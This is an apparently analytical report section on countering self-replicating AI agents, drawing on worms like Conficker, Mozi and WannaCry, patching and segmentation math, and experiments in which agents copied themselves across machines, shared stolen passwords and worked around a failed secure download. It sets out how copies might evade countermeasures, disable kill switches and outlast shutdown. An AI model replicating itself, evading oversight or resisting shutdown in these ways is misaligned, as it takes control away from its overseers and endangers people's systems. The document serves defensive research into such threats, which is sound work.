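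### Conficker's signed updates

Conficker was a worm that spread through a flaw in Windows. Each infected machine used the date to calculate a list of 250 web domains and looked for an update at every one that existed. Police therefore had no fixed servers to seize, and the worm's creators needed to register only one domain on the day's list. Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran (2009) report in *An Analysis of Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points* that many groups worked out the calculation, which let them register the domains too.

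Researchers could count infected machines this way but could not send them removal software. Conficker's creators signed each update with a private key, a number that only they had. Every copy of the worm contained the matching public key, which can check a signature but not create one, and discarded any file that failed the check.

So defenders tried to cut the channel instead of using it. Microsoft, antivirus companies, academics and the organisations that run the internet's domain names formed the Conficker Working Group and began registering or blocking all the domains in advance. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security, calls the blocking very successful despite a few errors. Those errors let Conficker's creators get an update through to nearly a million machines in early 2009.

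The new version, Conficker C, was a response to the blocking. It calculated 50,000 domains a day instead of 250, across more than 100 national and other domain endings, and the group had less than three weeks to arrange the blocking with all the countries involved. It also let infected machines update one another directly. Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran's *Conficker C P2P Protocol and Implementation* (2009) describes how two machines compared version numbers on contact, and the one with the older file took the newer one after checking its signature. Conficker's creators soon distributed other malicious software this way. In September 2009, Porras and colleagues wrote that defenders had nothing comparable to domain blocking to hinder these direct updates.

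The working group saw keeping Conficker's author from controlling the botnet as its greatest success, and not cleaning the infected machines as its greatest failure. A year after the outbreak, it estimated that five to thirteen million computers still had one of the early versions. That may be too high, since Porras and colleagues had put active infections at under four million in early 2009. Cutting the update channel left copies that could no longer adapt but were still running. *Post-mortem of a Zombie*, a study of the cleanup, found nearly a million machines still infected after six years, although the attackers had abandoned them.

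### Peer-to-peer sharing

In a peer-to-peer network, copies exchange updates directly, so there is no central server to seize. Mozi, a botnet of routers, video recorders and similar devices, worked this way. In August 2023 its activity collapsed, first in India and a week later in China. Researchers at the security company ESET, writing on WeLiveSecurity, traced the collapse to an update that replaced Mozi with a program that could do very little. Whoever sent the update had signed it with the correct private key. The researchers suspected either Mozi's creators or Chinese police who had forced the creators to cooperate.

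Mozi distributed its updates among hundreds of thousands of devices, but a single key still controlled them. Even so, the kill switch did not eradicate it. In *MoZombie*, Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen found an average of 12,501 infected devices a day in 2025, within the 10,000 to 20,000 range that earlier studies found before the takedown. Half of the infections lasted less than about ten hours, so Mozi evidently survives by repeatedly infecting devices. An update that removes every copy it reaches can't prevent this if some copies never receive it and many vulnerable devices remain.

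The network's connections were also less evenly spread than its design suggests. The contact lists of 71 percent of the other devices included 83 long-lived devices, 0.02 percent of the total. Mohammed and colleagues suggest that removing such devices, or filling the contact lists with false entries, could break up the network, but they tried neither.

The choice of channel therefore involves a trade-off for whoever designs the population.

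| | Central source | Peer-to-peer sharing | No channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | hours for a small file, but very slow for full weights unless the source is large | usually slower for small files, because copies have to find one another | changes appear only in new copies |
| How defenders can cut it | seize the servers or block their addresses | disrupt the contacts between copies | there is nothing to cut |
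| How defenders can use it | send removal software, as with Emotet and Qakbot | send false updates, or signed ones if they have the key | they can't, and must reach each copy some other way |
| What happens if it fails | copies keep running but stop adapting | the population may split into groups that update separately | nothing changes |

A population with no update channel is the hardest to take over. It is also the easiest to outlast, because any weakness it starts with stays until someone releases a new version.

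### Which updates a copy can trust

Signatures worked well for Conficker because its authors wanted to be the only source of updates. The problem is harder for AI agents that learn from one another, because any copy may discover something useful. If every copy holds the private key, defenders who capture one copy can sign updates for all of them. If only one copy holds it, the others can't publish what they learn, and updates stop when that copy disappears. Giving each copy its own key and requiring several to agree on an update would be safer, but identical copies can all make the same mistake.

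A signature also shows only who sent a message, not whether its contents are true. Defenders could leave a fake password where one copy will find it. If that copy shares passwords as the Toronto worm's copies did, it would honestly report the discovery, and other copies might reveal where they are by trying to use the password. Guan and colleagues did not test this. If it works, this countermeasure, unlike most, would spread from copy to copy as a blight does.

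Bacteria face a similar problem because viruses and harmful plasmids also bring in foreign DNA. Many bacteria have enzymes that cut up DNA lacking the cell's own chemical marks, roughly like a signature check. Some viruses get past these enzymes, which also destroy some foreign DNA that would have been useful.

AI copies could test each update before installing it. That works for a code change with an obvious purpose, such as fixing a crash, but less well for new weights, because a model can behave normally in every test and still contain a hidden response to a particular input. If the copies are identical, a harmful update that passes one copy's tests will probably pass the others' too.

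### Public model repositories

Replicators that run on downloadable models can also get updates from public repositories such as Hugging Face, which neither they nor their operators have to maintain. A new copy could download its weights there instead of getting them from its parent, and an existing copy could replace its model when developers publish a better one. In Palisade's tests, the success rate of one size of Qwen model rose from 0 to 13 percent between two releases. The samples were small, but they show how replicators could improve because of work that developers did for other reasons.

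Third parties control this source. A repository can delete a model, require users to identify themselves, limit downloads and record the addresses that requests come from. Those records might help defenders find the copies. Developers decide what to publish and what the model will refuse to do, so a replicator that automatically installs the newest model could end up with one that no longer cooperates. Some developers may also stop releasing their best weights.

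These controls have limits. Once a model is public, many people have the file, and so do the copies running on it. Deleting it from one repository would inconvenience legitimate users but not affect the copies, which can pass the file to each other. A repository also can't easily slip the copies an altered version of a known file, because they can check its fingerprint. They can't check a new model this way because they don't know in advance what the file should contain, so they have to trust the developer and the repository.

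Ordinary software repositories create the same dependence. The Toronto worm's new copies needed standard software packages, which the laboratory supplied from a local store that imitated the internet. On one host, secure downloads failed because of a set-up mistake. The agent worked out the cause and switched to an unencrypted connection, which got it the packages but removed one protection against tampering. An agent that keeps trying to get its updates may accept them from a source it has less reason to trust.

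Copies that can update therefore need not stay vulnerable to the same flaw for long, but they all depend on the same servers, key or repository. They can usually survive losing that source, because they keep running and are then no worse off than clones. The danger is much greater if someone else takes control of it. Whoever holds the key could shut down every copy with one update, even copies that run on five different base models and might share few other weaknesses.

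## Patching the machines that copies depend on

A patch acts on the machines that the copies need, whereas decoys, planted text and hijacked updates act on the copies themselves. A patch therefore works however varied the copies are, and defenders can apply one without capturing a copy or knowing which model it runs on.

A company can write one fix and offer it to hundreds of millions of machines, many of which install it automatically. But the fix has to reach the machines before the copies do, and it blocks only one way of getting in.

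### From a discovered flaw to a protected machine

A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maintainers don't yet know about, so it has no patch. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a report for the research group GovAI, Halstead and Righetti (2026) point to two delays after maintainers learn of a flaw. Maintainers need time to write and release a patch, and users take more time to install it.

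| Step | Who has to act | What causes delay |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | researchers, attackers or AI models | nobody has looked, or the finder keeps the flaw secret |
| Repair | the software's maintainers | they have to confirm the report, write a fix and check that it breaks nothing else |
| Distribution | the maintainers or the device's manufacturer | cautious companies release in stages, and some products have no way to receive updates |
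| Installation | the machine's owner | the owner wants to test the patch first, can't restart the machine yet or doesn't know about the problem |

Installation delays are especially dangerous because a published patch shows attackers where to look. They can compare the old program with the new one or read the security notice. The Toronto worm used this kind of public information to break into machines with newly published flaws. Copies with an update channel could all have a new notice within hours, while some owners wait weeks for a convenient time to restart their machines.

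### How many machines need the patch

If a patch protects a share c of the machines that copies might attack, the copies' reproduction number falls from R to R(1 − c). This is Lively's h × R, where h is the share still unprotected. The spread dies out once c exceeds 1 − 1/R, the same threshold that epidemiologists use for vaccination.

With R = 4, defenders need to protect more than 75 percent of machines. At the R of about 1.3 estimated from Palisade's tests, they would need to protect about 23 percent, and at an R of 10, 90 percent. The remaining machines are still vulnerable, but copies run into too many protected ones to sustain their spread. Copies already running remain until someone removes them.

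In the formula, copies choose targets at random from all machines. In practice, unpatched machines tend to cluster in the same badly run companies or cheap products. A copy on a neglected network may find mostly unpatched machines, so R could stay near 4 there even if 90 percent of the world's machines had the patch.

The speed of patching also matters. Suppose R starts at 4 and patching begins when the first copy starts to spread. If the number of unprotected machines halves every H days, R reaches 1 after 2H days, when a quarter of the machines are still unprotected. Over that time the copies' growth rate falls steadily to zero, so it averages half its initial value. Copies that initially double every D days therefore double about H/D times before their numbers begin to fall.

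The table shows how much a population would grow before it peaked. WannaCry's doubling time is Halstead and Righetti's figure for the hours before the kill switch was activated. The other two doubling times are the Toronto worm's average and a hypothetical three days.

| Copies double every | Unprotected machines halve every day | Every week | Every 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 hours (WannaCry) | a million-fold | until no vulnerable machines are left | until no vulnerable machines are left |
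| 1.6 days (Toronto worm) | 1.5-fold | 21-fold | 440,000-fold |
| 3 days | 1.3-fold | 5-fold | 1,000-fold |

Patches do little against a worm as fast as WannaCry unless they are installed before it arrives. The AI worms tested so far spread slowly enough that patching during an outbreak could work. The Toronto worm took about five days to reach half its network, though faster models and better harnesses will probably shorten that soon.

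### When an agent can try several routes

These estimates assume that the copies have only one way to break into a machine. WannaCry did, but an AI agent that fails to exploit one flaw can look for another.

If patching closes the only route the copies can use on 80 percent of machines, R falls from 4 to 0.8 and spread stops. Now suppose each machine has three possible routes, and each route is closed with probability 0.8, independently of the others. All three are closed on 0.8³, or 51 percent, of machines. Copies can still enter the other 49 percent, so R falls only to about 1.95.

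| Possible routes | Machines with every route closed, if each is closed on 80% | R | Share of machines on which each route must be closed to stop spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.8 | over 75% |
| 3 | 51% | 1.95 | over 91% |
| 5 | 33% | 2.7 | over 94% |
| 10 | 11% | 3.6 | over 97% |

Patching that stops an ordinary worm may only slow an agent. Each patch still fixes a vulnerability, but the agent needs only one that remains unpatched.

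Assuming that patches are installed independently is probably too pessimistic, because an owner who installs one usually installs the others too. If the same 80 percent of machines had every patch, R would be 0.8 however many routes there were. Most real networks presumably fall between independence and complete overlap.

The calculation also assumes that a copy can get in through any open route, but the Toronto worm often failed even when a route was open. A copy has more chances to find a route it can use when a machine has more of them open, so closing some helps even if one stays open.

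### What happened to the WannaCry patch

On 14 March 2017, Microsoft released a patch for the flaw that WannaCry would exploit 59 days later. In April, a group called the Shadow Brokers published a tool that the US National Security Agency had developed to exploit the flaw. WannaCry's makers used the tool in May.

Halstead and Righetti estimate that the worm infected about 230,000 computers in its first seven hours. Infections were still doubling about every 1.2 hours when Hutchins registered the domain. Two months of patching had therefore not brought R below 1, at least among the machines the worm was reaching.

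The patch probably limited the damage. About 400 million computers ran versions of Windows that WannaCry could have infected without the patch. In a deliberately simple projection, Halstead and Righetti assume there was no patch or kill switch and the worm kept doubling at the same rate. It reaches 24 million computers after eight more hours and all 400 million after about thirteen. They think this overstates the damage, partly because owners would have disconnected machines and the spread would have slowed once a third to a half of them were infected. The kill switch also stopped the worm so early that it is hard to tell how much of the difference between 400 million and the 230,000 computers actually infected is due to patching.

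The NotPetya worm struck on 27 June, using the same flaw. Halstead and Righetti write that the patch had been available for one to two months before both attacks, but it had been out for three and a half months before NotPetya. WannaCry had also given everyone a very public reason to install it. However, NotPetya also collected login details from infected computers and used them to enter others, so it could infect even fully patched computers. With these two routes and no AI to choose between them, it caused about $10 billion in damage by Halstead and Righetti's estimate, compared with roughly $1 billion for WannaCry.

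The longer record is more encouraging for defenders. Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of systems. One of them, ILOVEYOU, reached 50 million in ten days. Halstead and Righetti report that better security has since made such attacks much harder, and that states were behind the recent major ones. People with ordinary skills mostly can no longer carry out attacks like these, though patching is only part of the reason.

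### Repair backlogs in 2026

AI models now find flaws much faster than before, which should help defenders if somebody fixes them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) describes the security firm VulnCheck's critical review of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, so about 4 percent had been fixed.

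The percentage somewhat overstates the problem. Maintainers may have had little time to address the latest reports, and some of the flaws may be minor or hard to exploit. But if reports keep arriving faster than maintainers can fix them, the wait for a patch will grow, and better distribution or installation can't shorten it because both happen after the patch is written.

Large companies can do better. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*. Microsoft attributes the volume to language models. Its repairs have kept up to a considerable extent, and more of the work now falls to the organisations that have to test and install them. An organisation that falls a month behind now leaves far more published flaws open than it would have a year earlier.

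A replicator can't use an unfixed flaw it doesn't know about. But attackers can also search with AI, and since different models make some of the same mistakes, they may also find some of the same flaws. This could especially help defenders against identical copies. If the copies run on a downloadable model, defenders can use the same model to look for flaws and start with the ones it finds most easily. The maintainers would still have to write the fixes in time.

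### GovAI's estimates of worm damage

Defenders have no head start against a zero-day, since c is zero when the attack begins. Halstead and Righetti tried to estimate how much worse worms would become if AI made the most powerful zero-day attacks easier to develop.

One group of researchers defines an elite exploit as attack code that works on more than 10 million systems, gives the attacker at least administrator control remotely, and needs no action by the victim. They think developing one is the main obstacle to another WannaCry and is much harder than producing the rest of the worm. They asked what would happen if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone, to develop such an exploit in three months of full-time work.

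They built a risk model from attackers' abilities, their willingness to attack and the likely damage. Between July 2025 and January 2026, they also worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to survey cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events). Each round had 17 to 21 respondents, who had read an earlier version of the report. They compared a world in which AI stopped improving with one in which it provided this help, assuming in both that the models had no safeguards and anyone could download them.

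| Estimate | Effect of AI help with elite exploits |
|---|---|
| Expected yearly damage from the first major data-damaging worm attack (risk model) | up by about $1–10 billion |
| Chance of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 (median respondent) | roughly tripled |
| Total expected damage from such worms in 2026 (median respondent) | up two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars |

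The respondents' agreement on the overall scale is weaker evidence than it looks, because there were so few of them and they had all read the same analysis. They disagreed widely about details, such as how willing states would be to launch a worm. Halstead and Righetti call their figures order-of-magnitude guides.

The median expert expected AI to provide this much help in 2031, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2029. Both forecasts came before Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, which was far better at writing exploits than earlier models. Halstead and Righetti now consider the dates conservative and can't rule out that a model as capable as Mythos would meet their definition if it were freely downloadable and had no safeguards.

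Halstead and Righetti are unsure how AI affects the balance between offence and defence. They asked respondents about one policy meant to shift that balance, which would give vetted defenders access to an unrestricted model four months before anyone else could download it. The median respondent thought this would reduce the risk, but several doubted that four months would be enough. The 2017 NotPetya attack supports their doubt, since it did its damage three and a half months after the patch was released, and defenders under this policy would first have to find the flaws and write the patches.

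The report covers only worms that cannot change their own code as they spread, so its estimates apply to a faster, more capable WannaCry, not to an agent that tries several routes. Stopping such an agent would require more thorough patching, but the agents tested so far spread far more slowly than the worms in the report.

### Household devices

Patching helps least with cheap household electronics. The maker of an off-brand TV box may never release a security update, and the owner is unlikely to notice that anything is wrong.

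Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, studied whether AI models could spread across such devices, testing the steps in separate experiments. They work on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities.

*A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) tested whether the hardware could run a capable model at all. The researchers bought 15 Android TV boxes, each with 4 gigabytes of memory, for about $55 each. No single box could hold Google's Gemma 4, a model with 26 billion parameters, so they split it across all 15. It ran at only 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. At that speed, an agent that has to write 100,000 tokens to finish a task needs about three days.

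Another experiment tested whether a small model could set up AI software on unfamiliar devices. An agent with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. When agents left notes for later copies, the success rate rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as high as 84 percent in later ones (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). The weights stayed the same, so only the agents' knowledge changed. Advice from a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, made no measurable difference (Red Code, 2026, *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices*).

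Red Code, a security company, also says that the agents were Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 but that they installed Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. If so, the agents weren't copying themselves, and neither were the Claude agents in Palisade's tests.

The researchers tested spread on eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices. They put an agent on one and told it to find the others, copy itself over and set up a working model on each. GLM-5.2, a larger downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when doing them all in sequence. Zhou and Freeman project that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

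Breaking in was trivial in the test because the devices had a debugging connection that required no password. Zhou and Freeman therefore call the results an upper bound and write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Nolan quotes harsher criticism from Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, who objected that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that the agents had explicit instructions to spread and that the experiment "was engineered to succeed".

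Kurtzer is right that nobody has shown a small model spreading by itself across real devices. But ordinary malware already manages the step that the researchers made easy. *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that a botnet called Kimwolf infected more than two million devices, mostly off-brand Android TV boxes. The larger doubt is whether a model small enough for these devices can do the other steps reliably.

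Saxton tested a 1-billion-parameter model on a cheap single-board computer with 4 gigabytes of memory. It wrote about 13 tokens a second, over 30 times as fast as the 15 TV boxes together. It passed six of eight simple checks. In one that it failed, he listed three devices it could control and asked for a garage light that wasn't among them, and it issued a command to switch on the light anyway. One evening's test of one model is weak evidence, but a replicator on such hardware would probably have to choose between being quick and being careful.

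Zhou and Freeman expect the number of copies to double only every few days. Red Code gives setup times of 28 to 51 hours per device for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model and 71 to 150 hours for Gemma. If the number doubled every three days, one copy would take about two months to become two million. Even then, Stanciuc reports, a network the size of Kimwolf would have only about as much computing power as 40 Nvidia H100 chips, or one chip for every 50,000 devices. That would leave very little computing power for working out how to get past a countermeasure.

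Two months would be plenty of time to patch most Windows computers, but it may not help here, because c stays near zero if the manufacturer never writes a fix. A population of copies could persist on these devices even after all other devices were secure.

Internet providers are in a better position to act than the manufacturers. Stanciuc reports that the researchers suggest providers could look for large files moving between devices that don't normally communicate, and quarantine the customers involved. At half a byte per parameter, a common level of compression, a 9-billion-parameter model takes up about 4.5 gigabytes. That is roughly the size of a film, so providers couldn't identify it by size alone, but a TV box sending that much data to a stranger's TV box would look odd. Copies could avoid such transfers by downloading the weights from a public repository, but then the repository,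 rather than the provider, would have the record.

Providers could also block outside connections to the debugging port, which would protect every customer's device without changing the devices themselves. But a copy already on a home network could still reach other devices there.

### Segmentation, credentials and hosted models

Defenders can also limit what copies can reach once inside a network by using network segmentation, which divides the network into parts and blocks most traffic between them. Segmentation has an advantage over patching when agents can exploit many flaws, because it can block the connection whichever flaw they try to use.

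Suppose a network is divided into segments of 20 machines, and copies that enter a segment take over all of it. If each machine has a 2 percent chance of infecting another segment, a captured segment infects 0.4 others on average, so the outbreak dies out even though nothing can stop it within a segment. At 10 percent, each captured segment would infect two others on average, and the outbreak would grow.

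The shipping company Maersk lacked effective barriers to keep an infection from spreading. Halstead and Righetti recount that NotPetya reached its networks because someone had installed M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program, on a single computer. The Toronto worm did not encounter network segmentation either.

Revoking stolen passwords and access keys stops copies from logging in with them, which patches don't do. If copies share stolen passwords, as the Toronto worm's did, resetting a password makes it useless to all of them at once. But the reset also locks out legitimate users until they get new credentials, and a copy still on the machine may steal those too. Defenders therefore need to find the copies first or change the credentials from a machine they trust.

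A third central measure is to cut off agents that run on hosted models. Anthropic or OpenAI could do this to an agent built on Claude or GPT, as Google did with PROMPTFLUX. This works whether or not the machine is patched, as long as the company can identify the replicators' accounts. Agents with stolen access keys could evade the cutoff for a while by switching accounts.

Withdrawing access doesn't stop copies that already have the model they run on. If Anthropic or OpenAI had closed the agents' accounts during Palisade's tests, the original agents would have stopped, but the Qwen copies they had made would have kept running.

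### When a central update fails

Central distribution can also spread mistakes. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its Falcon software, which runs deep inside Windows to detect attacks. Windows computers that installed the update crashed, and many crashed again each time they restarted. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed treatment.

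CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then the update had crashed about 8.5 million computers, according to Microsoft's estimate. By comparison, WannaCry had infected 230,000 in seven hours. The computers that crashed had different owners, in different industries and countries, but all ran the same security product. Many could not stay running long enough to download the corrected file, so technicians had to repair them by hand.

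The usual precaution is to release an update to a small share of machines and wait before sending it to the rest. CrowdStrike has since adopted this for this type of update. The delay matters more when the attacker spreads quickly. During a one-day trial, copies that double every three days would increase by about a quarter, while a worm like WannaCry would double 20 times. A company facing a slow AI replicator usually has time to test its patch properly.

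Attackers can also take over a defender's update channel, as police took over Emotet's. NotPetya first reached its victims through M.E.Doc's software updates, which the attackers had altered on the company's servers. Owners who installed updates promptly were therefore infected early. A replicator with access to a popular program's update system could reach users' machines without breaking into each one, and ordinary patching would not keep it out.

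### Breeders as a central defence

People can protect crops centrally, as they do software. Plant breeders look for resistant varieties and replace susceptible ones, as seed companies did after the corn blight of 1970, and farmers can spray a growing crop with fungicide. The contrast between software that people repair deliberately and organisms that adapt only through natural selection therefore fits wild plants much better than farmed ones.

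Software defenders mostly gain speed, but they can also repair a machine in place. Seed companies need time to grow more resistant seed, while a software company can make unlimited copies of a patch at almost no cost. But the seed companies had also created the weakness exposed in 1970, by selling most farmers seed with the same useful cytoplasm. CrowdStrike's customers had become vulnerable in the same way.

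## When identical copies are more vulnerable than clones, and when less

Defenders need time to find and deploy a countermeasure, and the copies need time to find and spread a response to it. Variety, reasoning, updates and patching all matter because they affect which side finishes first, and by how much.

### The race in numbers

Suppose a countermeasure halves the number of copies every h days, and the copies need A days to find an answer and share it. From then on the answer protects every copy still running, and their number doubles every g days until the defenders deploy another countermeasure, D days later. Over the whole cycle, the population shrinks if

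A/h > D/g

With h = 1 and g = 3, copies that need five days to respond lose 97 percent of their population and take 15 days to grow back. Defenders who can produce a new countermeasure in under 15 days will shrink the population over time. If the copies respond in five hours, the defenders have only 15 hours to produce one.

Reasoning and updates shorten A. Patching lengthens g, and if it pushes R below 1, the copies don't grow back and the defenders can take as long as they like. Variety limits the damage because each countermeasure shrinks only the variants it works on. Uniformity helps defenders mostly by shortening D, since they can test ideas on one captured copy or a downloaded model and have the next countermeasure ready before they need it.

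When people did the work on both sides, the delays varied widely. A resistant version of WannaCry appeared within two days, while EmoCrash lasted six months. Attackers can now be very quick. Guan and colleagues note that attackers were using one of the 2026 flaws in their test network within 10 hours of its disclosure. For another, a working attack was public before most versions of Linux had a patch.

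### Four kinds of population

Suppose 10,000 copies face a countermeasure that removes half of the vulnerable ones each day. Each copy that can reason tries once a day to get around it, and one attempt in a thousand succeeds.

If the copies can't share what they learn, each has to find its own answer. A vulnerable copy lasts about 1.4 days on average, so the population makes roughly 14,000 attempts and about 14 copies escape. If they can, the first success comes after 2.4 hours on average, because 10,000 copies are trying at once. If it takes another three hours for every copy to fetch the answer, as with Conficker's update checks, about 8,600 copies are still running by then.

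A clonal weed does far worse at the same population size. If 10,000 plants halve in number each generation and the mutation rate is one in a million, the expected number of resistant mutants is 0.02. Real weeds are much more numerous, which makes a resistant mutant more likely, but form A of skeleton weed was very common and still never escaped its rust fungus.

| Population | Left out of 10,000 | Compared with a clonal weed | Deciding assumption |
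|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies that cannot adapt | only those the countermeasure missed | worse off | defenders can reach nearly every copy, and nobody edits the program |
| Exact copies that reason but cannot share | about 14 | better off | the copies have no shared blind spot and enough time to try things |
| Exact copies with an update channel | about 8,600 | much better off, or much worse | defenders do not control the channel |
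| Five equally common variants that cannot adapt | 0 to 8,000 | usually better off | the countermeasure does not hit something they all share |

Copies that can't adapt are more vulnerable than skeleton weed only if a countermeasure reaches them. Most countermeasures don't spread by themselves as a rust fungus does, so an exact copy on a forgotten server may be safer than skeleton weed in a wheat field.

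The figure of 14 for copies that reason alone depends heavily on how fast the countermeasure works. If it halved the population every hour instead of every day, the copies would make only about 600 attempts, and the chance that at least one escaped would be about 45 percent. If the copies shared a blind spot, the chance of any escaping would be zero, however slowly the countermeasure worked.

Defenders who take over an update channel can remove nearly all the copies at once, which no one can do to a weed.

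Variety also makes sharing harder. A newly discovered password is useful to any variant, but a repair to one harness may not fit another, and an adapter trained for one base model won't work on a different one. Five variants may therefore need five separate fixes. A designer who wants the protection of both variety and sharing has to accept a longer A for anything more complicated than a fact or an instruction.

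### How a population grows back

If a countermeasure leaves 10 of 10,000 copies and these double every three days, the population recovers after about ten doublings, or 30 days. A three-day doubling time is in line with the pace that Zhou and Freeman expect on household devices. But this assumes that the countermeasure no longer works on the survivors, which depends on why they survived.

A copy that survived by finding a way around the countermeasure is no longer affected by it, but one that survived because defenders missed it or its computer was switched off is as vulnerable as before. This difference doesn't matter if the defenders clean up only once, because all ten copies can then multiply freely. If the countermeasure stays in force, the vulnerable survivors must multiply faster than it removes them.

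The table covers the case where all ten survivors are still vulnerable. The first column shows how long the countermeasure would take to halve the number of copies if they stopped multiplying.

| Countermeasure halves the copies every | Resulting change in numbers | Time from 10 back to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| no longer in force | double every 3 days | 30 days |
| 6 days | double every 6 days | 60 days |
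| 4 days | double every 12 days | 120 days |
| 3 days | steady on average | no recovery expected |
| 2 days | halve every 6 days | the population dies out |

A countermeasure can therefore be too weak to cause a collapse and still quadruple the recovery time. It may also eliminate a very small population by chance. If it removes copies independently, with a halving time of four days, each survivor has a 75 percent chance of leaving no lasting descendants. The chance that every line dies out rises from about 6 percent with ten survivors to 75 percent with one, so finding and removing the last few copies is worth a good deal of effort.

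Resistance undermines this, because even one resistant copy among the ten can rebuild the population in about 40 days, only ten days longer than all ten would take.

Countermeasures are harder to maintain against software than against weeds. The rust in Australia sustains itself by living on the plants it attacks, but people have to keep renewing kill-switch domains and updating detection rules. Patches need less upkeep because later versions of the program normally include the fix.

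The copies may also try to switch the countermeasure off. Guan and colleagues assumed that an agent can disable any protection within its control, including a kill switch or monitoring program on the same virtual machine, so they ran their laboratory's controls on the host computers. Outside a laboratory, the equivalent would be a block in an internet provider's network or at a hosting company, out of reach of a copy that controls one customer's machine.

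### Stored copies and seed banks

Even when no copy is running, someone or something can restart the population from a file. Plants have a similar reserve in the seed bank, the living seeds in the soil. A farmer can kill every visible weed and see new ones the next spring. Some moth mullein seeds that the botanist William Beal buried in bottles in Michigan in 1879 sprouted in 2021.

But a seed bank shrinks unless plants add new seed. If half the seeds die or sprout each year and none are replaced, only about one of 10,000 is left after 13 years. Each seed can also produce only one plant, while a stored file isn't used up when it starts a copy, so one file can restart the population any number of times. Disks do fail, but a single backup on another disk protects against that.

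A seed sprouts when conditions suit it, but a stored copy of an agent needs something to start it, such as a scheduled task, another agent, a criminal, or a technician who restores a company's systems from an infected backup. If all of a population's stored copies depend on people to start them, the population is more like a germ in a laboratory freezer than a weed, because it cannot restart on its own.

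Stored copies also go out of date. An old copy still has the weakness that killed the others, while its passwords may have expired and the flaws it exploits may have been patched. If the countermeasure is still in force, the copy is exposed to it on starting, much as a seedling of form A is exposed to the rust. An update could save the copy if the update channel still exists and the copy has time to use it before the countermeasure takes effect.

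When a replicator uses a public model, most of the stored copy is already on thousands of disks, and nobody can erase all of them. The harness is scarcer. Guan and colleagues allow only the research team to use theirs, and their university is setting up a process to vet other researchers who want access. This makes a restart less likely until somebody else builds a comparable harness.

### Whether anyone could shut them all down

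METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, argued in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) that no decisive barrier prevented AI agents from multiplying outside human control. The agents could earn money, through email fraud for instance, and spend it on processors. METR doubted that authorities could shut down copies spread across many hidden groups of computers.

Researchers who have since built replicators make the same point. Clark's *Import AI 467* quotes the Toronto team's statement that "no single point of control can be taken offline to interrupt its spread". Landymore's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* reports that Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, thinks the world is fast approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices*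 (2026) quotes Anthropic's advice to make systems harder to infect and also to prepare for a world where replicators "are here to stay".

The argument for dispersal depends on the hidden groups failing independently. If there are 100 groups and investigators have an independent 95 percent chance of finding each one, about five will escape on average, and the chance of finding them all is 0.6 percent. But groups that run the same weights may well choose the same hosting companies, disguise payments in the same way or make the same mistake. If there is a 30 percent chance that such a shared habit exposes every group, the chance of a complete shutdown rises to about 30 percent. Insurgencies and criminal networks are notoriously hard to eliminate, but their members don't all think alike, so their survival is weaker evidence that groups of identical copies would survive.

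The experiments also depended on central machines more than these statements suggest. In the Toronto worm's 15 main runs, each new copy sent its queries back through its parents to the first attacking machine, which passed them to the shared pool of processors. Switching off that machine would have left every copy unable to reason. The researchers used this setup to run the experiments in parallel, but the worm's design does not require it. In their separate test, however, attempts to make a copy with its own local model succeeded 69 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent for ordinary copies that relied on a model elsewhere.

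Anthropic's test on imitation Android devices had a similar limitation. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) notes that the model directing the copying ran on a separate server because the imitation devices were too small for it. Palisade's chain from Canada to India is better evidence because the new copies ran their own models, but it covered only a few machines. So a large population could plausibly have no off switch, but nobody has yet demonstrated such a population.

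### Money and processors

In *AI Replication*, Rohlf (2024) called autonomous replication extremely unlikely in the short to medium term. He argued that agents need processors, storage and memory, and must pay for them or break into other people's machines. Language models need particular graphics processors, and no model at the time could find and exploit software flaws well enough to seize them.

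Rohlf's economic argument is milder than his conclusion. He thought an agent would probably earn more than enough from legitimate online work, such as writing or reporting software flaws for a reward, to keep running and copying itself. That income would not pay for training new models, but crime might. He put the average ransomware payment in 2024 at about $5 million. On this account, a lack of money would limit the copies' improvement more than their survival.

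Competition from businesses for chips may be a stronger economic argument than the one Rohlf made. Clark reports a calculation by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that an H100 chip able to run a human-level software engineer should rent for over $250,000 a year, 15 times the current price. At the current price of roughly $17,000, one $5 million ransom would rent about 300 chips for a year. But if rogue copies become good enough to earn an engineer's salary, so will the legal copies that businesses run. Businesses would then bid up the rent until a rogue copy had little left over from its earnings to spend on multiplying.

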